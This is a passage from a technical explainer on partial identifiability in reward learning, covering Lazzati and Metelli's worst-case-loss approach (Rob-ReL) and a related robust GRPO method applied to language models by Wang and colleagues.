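The theorem doesn't affect plain text generation, where appending a token to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix. It can matter when a language model uses tools or talks with people, because the next prefix then includes a tool's output or a user's reply. A software update or a new group of users can change how likely these outputs and replies are.

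Even then, whether the theorem applies depends on the kind of data. It applies to data that reflect only averages over outcomes, such as records of which actions an agent chose, and probably also to judgments of proposed commands that nobody has run yet. It doesn't apply if annotators compare complete transcripts that include the tool's output, because unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of those transcripts determine the rewards of the outcomes that can occur, up to potential shaping.

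Even complete transcripts give no information about outcomes that couldn't occur in the old environment, such as a new kind of error message. The reward for such outcomes depends on how the network generalises.

### Choosing for the worst reward that fits

The framework of Skalse and colleagues classifies data as sufficient or insufficient for a use, but not how costly an insufficiency could be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure that cost. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all rewards that fit the data, and let $L(r,x)$ be the loss from decision $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. They choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss, which is

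$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

If this value is small, the ambiguity hardly matters for that use. If it is large, no decision is safe without more data or stronger assumptions.

In the earlier example, the better answer was always longer, so the data determined only that the weights of quality and length add up to 1. If neither weight can be negative, the reward gap between two answers that differ only by 100 words is between 0 and 1. The robust estimate of this gap is 0.5, which is wrong by at most 0.5, while an arbitrary reward that fits the data could be wrong by as much as 1.

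The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one agent's behaviour is than another's. It finds the smallest and largest differences that fit the data and returns the midpoint. With high probability, its error is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$ above the smallest possible worst-case error, which it also estimates to within $\varepsilon$. The proof requires at least one reward to satisfy every constraint with some margin, which is impossible if the verdicts contradict each other.

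The required numbers of samples and computing steps are guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. But in text, each prefix is a state, and there are far too many prefixes to apply this result directly.

The preprint's only experiment uses a simulated road with 12 states. After six pieces of feedback, the difference in value between two ways of driving could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Since that range includes zero, the feedback wasn't enough to tell which way was better. Rob-ReL estimated the difference as 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, when the true difference was 0.39. A reward function chosen arbitrarily from those that fit the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The version published at ICLR 2026, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, describes further numerical simulations. Rob-ReL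 doesn't seem to have been tested on language models.

The choice of loss matters a great deal for language models because comparisons leave a free constant for each prompt. Unless developers fix these constants by convention, average reward can be arbitrarily low under reward functions that fit the data. Regret, the shortfall from the best decision under the same reward function, doesn't have this problem because the constants cancel.

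Wang and colleagues have tried a related method on language models. They consider every reward function whose scores for the responses to a prompt differ from the reward model's by at most $\delta$ in total. If responses A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0 and $\delta = 2$, maximising the worst-case reward means writing A and B equally often, even though A scores higher. Minimising the worst-case regret means writing A 75% of the time and B 25%. As $\delta$ approaches zero, minimising regret leads to always writing A, and as $\delta$ grows, the probabilities of all three responses become equal.

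The practical version approximates this rule by adding a bonus to GRPO's rewards, and allows for larger errors as the language model moves away from the reference model. Its highest score from a separate reward model during training was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, neither of which allows for errors in the reward, and 0.79 for the method based on worst-case reward.

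This doesn't test the framework of Lazzati and Metelli, because the rewards that Wang and colleagues consider all lie near one fitted reward. A very different reward could fit the comparisons equally well. A researcher might test the framework directly by freezing a reward model's features and assuming that annotators make no mistakes. Each comparison would then put a linear constraint on the weights of the scalar head. If the weights were also bounded, a linear program could compute the full range of reward gaps for any new pair of responses.
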